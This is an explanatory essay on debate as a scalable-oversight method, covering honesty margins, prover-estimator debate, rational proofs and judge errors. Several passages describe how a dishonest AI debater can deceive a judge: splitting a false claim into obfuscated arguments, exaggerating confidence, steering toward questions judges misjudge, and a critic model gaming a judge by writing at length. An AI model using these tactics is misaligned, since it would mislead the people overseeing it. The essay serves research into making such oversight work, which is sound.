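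At first, the dishonest debaters won by simpler means, so the researchers changed the rules. Some debaters gave evasive answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Others used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning later, so the researchers added *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.

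Debaters could also win by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater gives it 98 per cent while the dishonest one gives it 99.99 per cent. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored probabilities with a logarithmic rule, under which this exaggeration lowers the dishonest debater's score by about 0.09 on average.

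They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics problem they studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defend each assertion by repeating the same method.

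A debater can hide a flaw by splitting a false claim into assertions whose truth depends on an unknown fact. In a deliberately silly example, a debater defends the claim that 15 is prime by asserting that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even, and that if this digit is even, then 15 is prime. The second assertion is false if the digit is even, and the first is false if it is odd, so nobody can tell which is false without knowing the digit. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each assertion again using another unknown fact, so that exactly one of four is false, each with equal probability. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. In a real debate, the supporting claims must also sound relevant, and many such claims can be found in physics.

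Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. In two partial examples, the researchers wrote out less than half of the argument and already had about 30 steps. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

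This evidence shows that skilled people can build such arguments, but the report gives no win rates, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The value of obfuscation was less clear in free-form debates because dishonest debaters had many other tricks. Still, obfuscation arose among people trying to win, and training rewards models for finding winning strategies.

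Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts miss these flaws because much of their knowledge is not in the form of an argument. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may rightly be 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to derive it in steps a layperson could check. When a dishonest opponent supplies such steps for a wrong answer, the physicist still rejects the conclusion by intuition, but that intuition may not help find the bad step. A trained model may also have learned many things that it cannot justify step by step.

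### How small the margin becomes

Suppose each claim rests on *q* subclaims, the debate goes down *d* levels, and a false answer depends on a single false claim at the bottom. If Bob guesses its location at random, he finds it with probability 1/*q^d*. With ten subclaims and five levels, that is 1 in 100,000. If winning is worth 1, honest Alice always earns 1 and dishonest Alice earns 0.99999 on average, so her honesty margin is 0.00001.

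An optimization error of 0.001 is a hundred times this margin, so the guarantee would still hold if Alice lied on every question. To ensure that she lies on at most one question in ten, training would have to bring her within one millionth of her best possible reward. The training signal is also very rare, because Bob needs about *q^d* debates on average to catch a flaw, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. A batch of 1,000 debates in which Alice always lies has only a 1 per cent chance of including one that she loses.

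The margin depends heavily on how well Bob can guess. The table shows how his chance of reaching the false claim varies with his chance of choosing the correct branch at each level.

| Chance of the right choice at each level | Five levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| **10% (random)** | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 |
| **50%** | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| **90%** | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| **99%** | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Even a moderately good critic restores a useful margin in a short debate. Obfuscation therefore works best when Alice can choose a breakdown in which Bob's knowledge doesn't help him, which the rules allow.

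Bob could check every step instead of guessing, but debate is meant to avoid that work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI that solves a problem in a modest number of steps, each of which a human could follow only after a long expansion. If there are 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones, the full argument has a million steps. A debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2,000. If Bob can't tell which step to dispute, he has to check the full million to avoid guessing.

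The same work explores a remedy that works for some kinds of problem but not others. Bob constructs related problems whose answers he already knows and challenges Alice to solve them. In the factoring example, he could multiply two secret primes and ask her which interval contains a factor of the product. Her failure would show that she had no basis for her original claims.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models could use learned shortcuts to work through arguments too large for anyone to write out. They now think that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't overturn its conclusion. For example, if a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the final claims are false, checking one of those claims at random exposes a false conclusion at least one time in ten. Prover-estimator debate, a newer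 protocol, builds on this kind of robustness.

Limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to *MA*. *MA* contains the problems for which one party can write out a complete proof that a fast, randomized checker can verify. It is not much larger than NP, which a judge could already handle with only one debater.

### Paying a prover by a scoring rule

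Very small margins also occur in schemes with no opponent, such as rational proofs, where a client pays a prover for a computation. The first protocol in *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) counts the assignments that make a logical formula true. A formula with *n* true-or-false variables has 2^*n* possible assignments, and counting those that make it true is believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

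The prover sends only *y*, the number of assignments it claims satisfy the formula. The client picks one of the 2^*n* possible assignments at random, tests whether it satisfies the formula, and pays the prover by the Brier score, as though the prover had forecast a probability of *y*/2^*n* that it would. For example, the formula "(*a* or *b*) and *c*" is true for three of its eight assignments, so the honest forecast is 0.375. A prover who reports four is in effect forecasting 0.5, and on average earns 0.125², or about 0.016, less than an honest prover.

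One random test is therefore enough to make the exact count the uniquely best report, although the client never verifies it. But the incentive is tiny for large formulas. If payments range from 0 to 1, a miscount by one lowers the expected payment by 2^(−2*n*). For 20 variables this is less than 10⁻¹², so with a maximum payment of a million dollars, the mistake would cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Telling the two reports apart by their payments would take about a trillion random tests, while the formula has only about a million assignments to check.

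A prover can do almost as well with very little work. If it tests 1,000 random assignments and reports the fraction that satisfy the formula, it loses at most 0.00025 on average. When about half of the million assignments satisfy the formula, its count will typically be wrong by more than 10,000. The harm depends on what the client needs. If 70 per cent of the assignments satisfy the formula and the client only wants to know whether most do, a prover whose report gives the wrong answer loses at least 0.04. If the true share is very close to half, the prover can give the wrong answer and again lose almost nothing.

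Asking several questions in sequence makes the problem worse. A prover might accept a small loss on the first answer if the lie led to more profitable questions later. Azar and Micali prevent this by keeping the total of all later rewards below the smallest loss from a lie in the current round. If that loss is 10⁻¹² in the first round, the reward for the second answer can be only about 10⁻¹² as large as the first, and the smallest loss from a lie in the second round is about 10⁻²⁴. Exact optimizers would still be honest in every round. With polynomially many rounds, rational proofs cover exactly PSPACE, as debate does in its original form.

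### Which problems allow a larger gap

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* extends the utility gap to a team that shares one payment. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once questioning starts. With a gap of α(*n*), where *n* is the length of the question, leading the client to the wrong final answer costs the team at least 1/α(*n*). Mistakes along the way don't count if the final answer is right. An earlier definition by Azar and Micali required every deviation to be costly, but their own protocol didn't meet it.

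A client with several provers can compare their answers. In one protocol, the client asks the first prover six questions and the second prover one of those six, chosen at random. If the two provers would answer any of the six differently, the client has at least a one-in-six chance of noticing.

This makes a large gap possible even for *NEXP*, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. The provers first answer yes or no. If they say no, they receive 0.5. If they say yes, the client questions them with an existing procedure that always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most a third of the time, and they receive 1 if it accepts. Wrongly saying no therefore earns them 0.5 less than the correct answer would. Wrongly saying yes earns at most a third on average, which is at least one sixth less than the 0.5 they would get for saying no. With an optimization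 error of 0.01, the provers could answer at most 6 per cent of questions wrongly.

A second protocol for the same problems sets payments using the Brier score. It needs much less computation and communication, but a wrong answer may reduce the payment by only an exponentially small amount. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* leaves open whether any protocol can be this efficient and still make the loss for a wrong answer large.

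The paper also determines exactly which problems each size of gap allows. It describes them in terms of a computer that can send a batch of hard questions to an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers each one in a single step.

| Least loss from a wrong answer | Problems that a team of provers can settle |
|---|---|
| **Constant** | Solvable in polynomial time with a fixed number of NEXP questions |
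| **1 divided by a polynomial in *n*** | Solvable in polynomial time with polynomially many NEXP questions |
| **Exponentially small** | Solvable in exponential time with NP questions, which may be exponentially long |

Intuitively, more questions mean a smaller loss because a client who divides a fixed budget equally among *k* questions can stake only 1/*k* of it on each, and one wrong answer may be enough to change the conclusion.

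Large gaps are also possible when the client is very weak. Chen and colleagues give protocols with polynomial gaps for a client whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so it can't read the whole question. These protocols cover problems such as finding the largest set of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. If the client can run longer but has only logarithmic memory and randomness, even a constant gap is enough for many such problems.

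All these results assume the provers can compute the right answer. A model that can't find the largest group in a network can't earn the honest reward, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Its optimization error on that question is then at least as large as the gap, and the guarantee doesn't restrict which wrong answer it gives.

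## How much optimization error do newer debate protocols tolerate?

The tolerance depends on how fragile the arguments are and how many levels deep they go. For a fairly robust argument three levels deep, prover-estimator debate tolerates an optimization error of about 0.0002, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. At ten levels, it tolerates about a hundred-millionth. A random search for one hidden flaw among many subclaims would leave far smaller margins. Newer protocols do better because they guarantee a reward only for arguments that can survive some errors.

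### How fragile an argument is

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 60 published studies on a question support some statistical assumption, and she lists 40 that she says do. Her conclusion fails only if at least ten of the 40, a quarter of them, do not support it. The *stability* of this argument, written ρ, is 4. In general, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability assigned to each subclaim is off by at most *x*, the resulting probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ*x*.

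Someone who gives each of the 40 studies a 5 per cent chance of failing expects two failures on average. Overturning the conclusion takes ten. This is most likely to happen if there is a 20 per cent chance that exactly ten studies fail together and an 80 per cent chance that none do. The conclusion then has a 20 per cent chance of failing, four times the chance for any single study. The chance can't be higher than that, because the average number of failures would then exceed two.

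In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability behind the main theorem on prover-estimator debate. The original definition limited the error on each subclaim given every possible set of answers to the earlier ones, which ruled out bundled doubts. If the 40 studies failed independently, a 5 per cent doubt about each would overturn the conclusion only about once in 50,000 times, so an argument could shrink errors and have a ρ below 1. The corrected definition allows bundled doubts, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument that errors could overturn, because someone can always put all their doubt on one scenario in which the conclusion fails.

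An argument with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, since a 5 per cent doubt about each step can add up to 50 per cent. If Alice could list only 50 supporting studies out of 99, she would lose her majority with a single mistake, and ρ would be 50. But an argument with three true subclaims, any two of which are enough, has a ρ of only 1.5.

### One round of prover-estimator debate

Alice is the *prover*, who defends an answer, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only states probabilities. Alice begins by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

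1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability to each possible combination of answers to them.
3. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the current claim true (1) or false (0).
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she earns.
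5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

Step 4 therefore rewards Alice, on average, for predicting the direction in which Bob contradicts himself. In the last round, the human judge decides the claim, and Alice gains or loses reward according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability. She has to supply the evidence for that claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to how the debate went.

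The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 in the last. Alice also gets an opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. This reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims.

With a single level, the 60-study example has an opening reward of 1/16 and stakes of 1/4 and then 1. The true answer is yes, and Alice says so, but Bob gives it a probability of only 0.6. If Bob is then honest about the studies, they imply a probability of 1. Alice has said that 0.6 is too low, so she earns a quarter of the 0.4 gap, or 0.1. If Bob instead stays consistent with his 0.6, he must leave the conclusion a 0.4 chance of failing, and because ρ is 4, this means understating at least one study by 0.1 or more. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms it, and she again earns at least 0.1. Bob's false estimate saved him only 0.4 × 1/16,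 or 0.025, of the opening reward.

The same reasoning works at any depth. Bob can pass an error down to the subclaims instead of contradicting himself. The error may shrink by a factor of ρ, but the stake grows by the same factor. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this guarantee *completeness*.

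### What a lie earns

The matching guarantee, *soundness*, limits Alice's payoff from lying. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff below 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and neither debater can find the flaw in them.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of them essential. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are consistent because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the judge confirms the subclaim and she earns 0.1, but one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she earns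 nothing. Bob can therefore defend his answer without finding the false subclaim, as long as his probabilities correctly reflect his uncertainty about which one it is.

For more complicated arguments, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the correct answers. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the correct answers, the proof adjusts them so that the test fails. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test succeeds. Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and how large he needs to be, but he still has to be found through training.

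Bob's size is on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² operations, each of which may consult Alice's strategy, where *q* is the number of subclaims per level and *n* is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁵⁴ for 60, so the bound is useful only when each level has few subclaims. An argument from 60 studies would need some intermediate structure. Halving η also quadruples Bob's size.

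Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. A much stronger Alice might be able to use arguments that Bob could not defend against.

### The equilibrium theorem

The honesty margin, which is how much more an honest answer is worth than a lie, is about 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine completeness and soundness into a theorem about approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. She has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy for a particular strategy of Alice's. If each debater's optimization error is below ε/ρ^(*d*+1), Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

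The factor of 5 comes from adding up several sources of error. Alice's optimization error, Bob's optimization error and Bob's η contribute at most ε each. The remaining 2ε covers questions on which Alice lacks a stable argument or can't answer every subclaim.

The theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 75 per cent of questions when ε is 0.05. The table shows how small the optimization error must be.

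| Stability ρ | Three levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| **2** | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| **4** | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
| **10** | 0.000005 | 0.0000000000005 |

To guarantee 95 per cent instead of 75, ε must be 0.01, which divides every entry by five. Stability still makes the margin much larger. With 60 subclaims per level and three levels, the margin would be 1/216,000 if Bob searched at random for one false claim, compared with 1/256 here when ρ is 4.

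The theorem also requires Alice to have a stable argument on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions, and to be able to answer every subclaim on all but the same fraction. For a ρ of 4 and an ε of 0.05, that allows about one exception in 5,000 questions at three levels and one in 84 million at ten. The requirement is so strict because an honest Alice without a suitable argument might lose about 1 on a single question, which at three levels would cancel her guaranteed earnings on 256 others.

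### Reading success from the payoff

A developer could in principle tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. The proof implies that if this payoff is at least (1 − 3ε)/ρ^(*d*+1) and Bob's reply is within the allowed error of the best one, Alice answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0033. An Alice who always lied would earn at most about 0.0004 against such a Bob.

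Measuring this difference could take many debates, because Alice can gain or lose as much as 1 in the last round alone. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 debates has a standard error of 0.001. A payoff above the threshold is also ambiguous unless the developer has separate evidence that Bob plays well, because Alice would also get a high payoff if Bob believed her lies. In *When Debate Fails*, an early attempt to train the protocol, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the prover's reward stayed negative or near zero, though they did not scale the rewards as the theorem prescribes.

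### Choosing claims by how much depends on them

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. It relies on the corrected definition of stability being the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, an existing measure in complexity theory. In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Kulkarni and Tal (2016) describe this measure as equal, up to a constant factor, to randomized certificate complexity, which is roughly the number of entries a randomized checker must read to verify an untrusted proof.

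Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she states an answer to each of them. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0 by solving a linear program:

minimize *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_*q*, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is ρ. In the example with 60 studies, every sensitive block contains at least ten of the 40 studies that Alice lists, so a weight of 0.1 on each of the 40 is enough, for a total of 4.

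To check that no smaller total is possible, we can solve the opposite problem of assigning weights to the blocks. We make the total weight as large as possible while keeping the combined weight of the blocks that contain any one study at or below 1. Giving equal weight to every set of ten studies from the 40 also achieves a total of 4, because each study belongs to a quarter of these sets. The two problems always have the same optimum, so ρ is exactly 4.

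The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that a certain dataset is authentic. That subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1, and the total rises to 5. Bob then picks that subclaim one time in five, rather than the one time in 41 he would if he chose uniformly among the 41 subclaims.

Before the debate, the parties agree on a limit for ρ and on how answers to subclaims determine a conclusion. At each level, Alice loses at once if her answers don't imply her claim or if the total weight exceeds the limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way. At the last level, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

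The proof of soundness starts from the fact that correct answers to the subclaims imply the correct conclusion. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would therefore reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1. All the subclaims together have a weight of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at the next level, where Alice is again defending something false. After *d* levels, the judge faces a false answer, or Alice has already lost, with probability at least ρ^(−*d*).

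With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. If the judge is perfect, an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss exposes a lie. About 190 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one loss when Alice is lying. At ten levels, reaching the same chance would take about three million runs.

### What a dominant strategy adds

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is clearly true for Alice, because she always wins if she is honest and has a suitable argument. It is less exact for Bob, because if he happened to know which subclaim was false, he could do better in a single run by choosing it than by sampling. Sampling guarantees him a minimum chance of catching a lie in each run, and over enough runs he is almost certain to catch one.

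In this protocol, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. Unlike Bob in prover-estimator debate, he doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice or any idea which of her answers are false. Ordinary software could take his role wherever it can solve the linear program, but this may be difficult for complicated arguments because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims. The guarantee also applies to each question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

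Neither paper compares the protocols by their tolerance for optimization error, so the comparison here is an inference from their theorems. A dominant strategy removes the dependence on the opponent's strategy, but honesty still beats lying by only a small margin per run, and the developer needs repeated runs to enlarge it. If winning is worth 1, lying in the example lowers Alice's expected reward by only 1/64 per run. The developer can enlarge this margin by giving the reward only if Alice wins every run. Averaging the results of many runs would reduce the noise but leave the margin unchanged. The table shows the effect of requiring Alice to win every run when the optimization error is 0.01.

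| Runs Alice must win | Honesty margin | Largest share of questions with lies |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.016 | 64% |
| **10** | 0.15 | 7% |
| **50** | 0.54 | 2% |
| **190** | 0.95 | 1% |

The table holds the optimization error fixed, which may be optimistic because repetition also gives an honest debater more chances to make a mistake. If Alice intends to tell the truth but makes a losing mistake in one run out of 100, she would win all 190 runs only 15 per cent of the time. Allowing her a few losses would not help much, since a liar might lose only one run in 64. Repetition therefore works well only if training has already made the rate of honest mistakes far lower than the rate at which Bob catches lies.

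### Why a better protocol can't avoid the cost

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats the judge as a black box giving only verdicts needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to the judge. In the example, a checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95 per cent of the time. The 190 runs use one question each, so there is little room for improvement.

The proof covers even a checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob on its side and can question Alice as much as it likes. Suppose the conclusion is true and the checker asks the judge *m* questions. At each level, the weights from the dual linear program give a way to choose a sensitive block at random so that no subclaim is in it with probability above 1/ρ. Some block therefore receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's questions to the judge. Combining such blocks across *d* levels gives a set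 of bottom-level answers that the checker asks the judge about with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If those answers were different, the conclusion would be false, but the checker would usually see no difference. The argument assumes that the bottom-level questions are all distinct, since otherwise one verdict could settle several of them.

The judge can need far less time if Bob knows where the flaw is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that with all-powerful debaters, a judge can settle every problem that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For example, in a computation with a million simple steps, Alice writes down each step's result and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer and three of Alice's values, 23 bits in all.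 In the lower bound, by contrast, Bob can recognize a false answer only by asking the judge, and the factor ρ^*d* arises because he can't locate the flaw.

A protocol with one prover instead of two debaters still needs robustness. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single prover with limited computing power that carries out a long computation using many human judgments. If changing up to a fraction *x* of the judgments never changes the result, a checker can verify the result with only about 1/*x* of them, up to a constant factor. For example, if overturning the result takes errors in more than 10 per cent of the judgments, 29 random checks will find an error in a wrong result with 95 per cent probability. The number of checks doesn't multiply from level to level because the robustness condition applies to the whole computation, which the parties must fix in advance.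 If the result depends on every judgment, the checker may have to verify all of them.

### When only unstable arguments exist

If a true answer has only unstable arguments, an honest Alice can't show that it is true. In the October protocol, she loses as soon as she presents such an argument. The developer can raise the limit on ρ to allow such arguments, but an argument whose *q* subclaims are all essential has a ρ of *q*, so the number of runs is again on the order of *q*^*d*.

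The incentives on such questions can also favour dishonesty. Suppose that 50 of 99 studies support a claim, the limit on ρ is 4, and there is only one level of subclaims. If Alice reports the count honestly, she loses even though her conclusion is true, because her ρ is 50. If she claims 66 supporting studies, her ρ is about 3.9, and she wins a single run unless Bob picks one of the 16 false ones, so she wins 76 per cent of the time. If only 49 studies supported the claim, her conclusion would be false and the same report would contain 17 false studies, but she would still win 74 per cent of the time. Repeated runs would make her lose in all three cases, so the developer cannot treat a loss as proof that the conclusion is false.

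Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety, because Bob can limit Alice's payoff from lying even when arguments are unstable. But when honest arguments are too often unstable, the equilibrium theorem no longer shows that Alice will tell the truth. Safety then depends on the developer noticing that her payoff is below the threshold and not relying on her answers.

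Beth Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol does not solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling certain honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. She also objected that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition admits these arguments, but their large ρ makes them resource-intensive. She would like a protocol that also accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could quickly find any flaw in it, as they could with the proof behind the Miller-Rabin test.

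Redundancy can make some arguments more stable. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof, under the original definition, that enough independent evidence for the basic claims always makes a stable argument possible. Under the corrected definition, a majority vote can't bring ρ much below 2 when there are many pieces of evidence, because the conclusion fails if half of them fail together. Developers would also need reason to believe the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell.

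Alice must still be able to answer the subclaims. Irving notes that an algebraic encoding could give any problem plenty of redundant evidence, but the redundancy would be meaningless without this requirement. Barnes mentions translation learned without parallel texts as a case where a model may know something it can't support with a compact and stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it is unclear what independent evidence would look like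 in that case.

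## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

The protocols so far assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. If the judge makes random mistakes, the honesty margin shrinks, but honesty still earns more than lying. Mistakes that debaters can find and exploit are worse, because lying can then earn more than honesty, even if the judge is right 99 per cent of the time.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

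If the judge reverses a random 10 per cent of verdicts, a debater who would always have won wins 90 per cent of the time, and one who would always have lost wins 10 per cent. Every difference in the chance of winning therefore shrinks by a fifth. In Li and colleagues' protocol, where a lie lowered the chance of winning a run by 1/64, the honesty margin falls from about 0.016 to 0.0125. The debaters then need a smaller optimization error, but honesty remains the better strategy as long as the judge reverses fewer than half of all verdicts.

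A *systematic* error favours the same side each time a question comes up. If most people share a misconception, the honest debater loses on that question however often the judges hear it, so the honesty margin for that question is negative. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for such errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, and letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to misjudge. They warn that results from mathematics may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answer, and that it is hard to say how low the error rate must be.

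A systematic error does the most damage when debaters can steer towards it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the model that criticized answers soon dominated the game by writing at length, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

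### Why 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

If the debaters had no influence over which question reaches the judge, a judge with a measured accuracy of 99 per cent would get about one debate in a hundred wrong.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer and has 500 possible lines of argument, each ending in a different false claim for the judge to assess. The judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of such claims. If these errors are independent, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that the judge will accept at least one of the 500 claims. With 100 lines the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten it is 10 per cent. If Alice learns which line works, the judge will wrongly decide every debate in which she uses it.

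Some protocols limit Alice's control by letting Bob choose which subclaim the judge sees. But she still writes the subclaims, so she can look for a way to divide the question that puts her false claims where the judge is likely to make mistakes.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes this problem as a difference between the distribution of questions people normally receive and the distribution that trained debaters put to the judge. People get a small share of ordinary questions wrong, and debaters might concentrate on strange questions that almost all fall within that share. The developer can see which questions the debaters choose, but can't measure the judge's accuracy on them without knowing the right answers. That accuracy may also fall as training continues.

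An accuracy of 99 per cent is optimistic for hard questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent.

Letting the judge check a few facts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an unaided judge picks the right side in 98 per cent of debates. The judge then uses a fact-checking tool on one statement by the honest debater, and rules against that debater if the tool marks the statement false. If the tool marks 5 per cent of true statements false, the judge's accuracy falls to about 93 per cent.

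Even a tool that checks statements perfectly can mislead a judge. A dishonest debater can surround one false claim with nine true but irrelevant statements. A randomly chosen statement then passes the check nine times in ten, and a judge who takes this as a sign of general reliability will trust the false claim more. An ideal reasoner would know how little the check reveals and would lose nothing from it on average, so the harm comes from a real judge giving the result too much weight.

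### Debate with a random judge

*Doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) presents a protocol that allows for judges who disagree. It treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of getting a yes. The debaters argue about the result of following a long written plan that calls for many such judgments. In one example, the plan is to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, which includes judging whether each study has a clear methodological flaw.

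Alice claims that the plan, carried out in full, would give the answer yes with a probability of at least two thirds. Bob claims that it would not. The debate then goes as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. She might say there is a 0.75 chance that a person would call a particular study flawed.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer to that step is yes. One honest debater is enough to make this draw fair.
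3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability.
4. After a challenge, the developer puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never challenges, Alice wins if the answer to the last step is yes.

The theorem assumes that the plan's true probability of answering yes is either above two thirds or below one third. An honest Alice then wins at least 60 per cent of debates when her claim is true. When it is false, she wins at most 40 per cent against an honest Bob, even if she has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate widens this gap, and the majority result of 101 debates is right about 98 per cent of the time.

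### How far an error can spread

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the plan to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of a yes changes by at most *x* on every question, the probability that the whole plan gives a yes can change by at most about *K* times *x*.

Some plans satisfy this easily. Suppose the plan is to pick one of 100 people at random and adopt that person's answer. If each person's probability of saying yes is off by 0.01, the result is off by at most 0.01, so *K* is 1. Another plan might be to check whether the number of people who say yes is odd. If each of the 100 answers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the result is wrong 43 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that it is almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that a single person's error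 can reverse.

The condition determines how accurate Alice's probabilities must be. The protocol sets *d* = 150*K* and requires her probability to differ from the share of people who say yes by less than 1/(4*d*), which is 1/600 when *K* = 1. If Alice says 0.75, she wins a challenge only if between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of people say yes.

Measuring a share this precisely takes a very large sample. The protocol asks for 192 × *d*² × ln 100 judgments. With *d* = 150, that is

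192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million judgments for one dispute.

This number comes from a cautious inequality in the proof. The proof needs the sampling error to stay below 1/1,200 about 98 per cent of the time, and the usual normal approximation suggests that about two million judgments would be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the constants differ in their computer-checked version of the theorem, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*.

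The number of judgments does not grow with the length of the plan, which is the theorem's main achievement. But with these constants, the protocol takes more human effort than asking people every question, unless the plan itself calls for millions of judgments. The number of judgments per dispute also grows with the square of *K*, so a plan with *K* = 10 needs about two billion.

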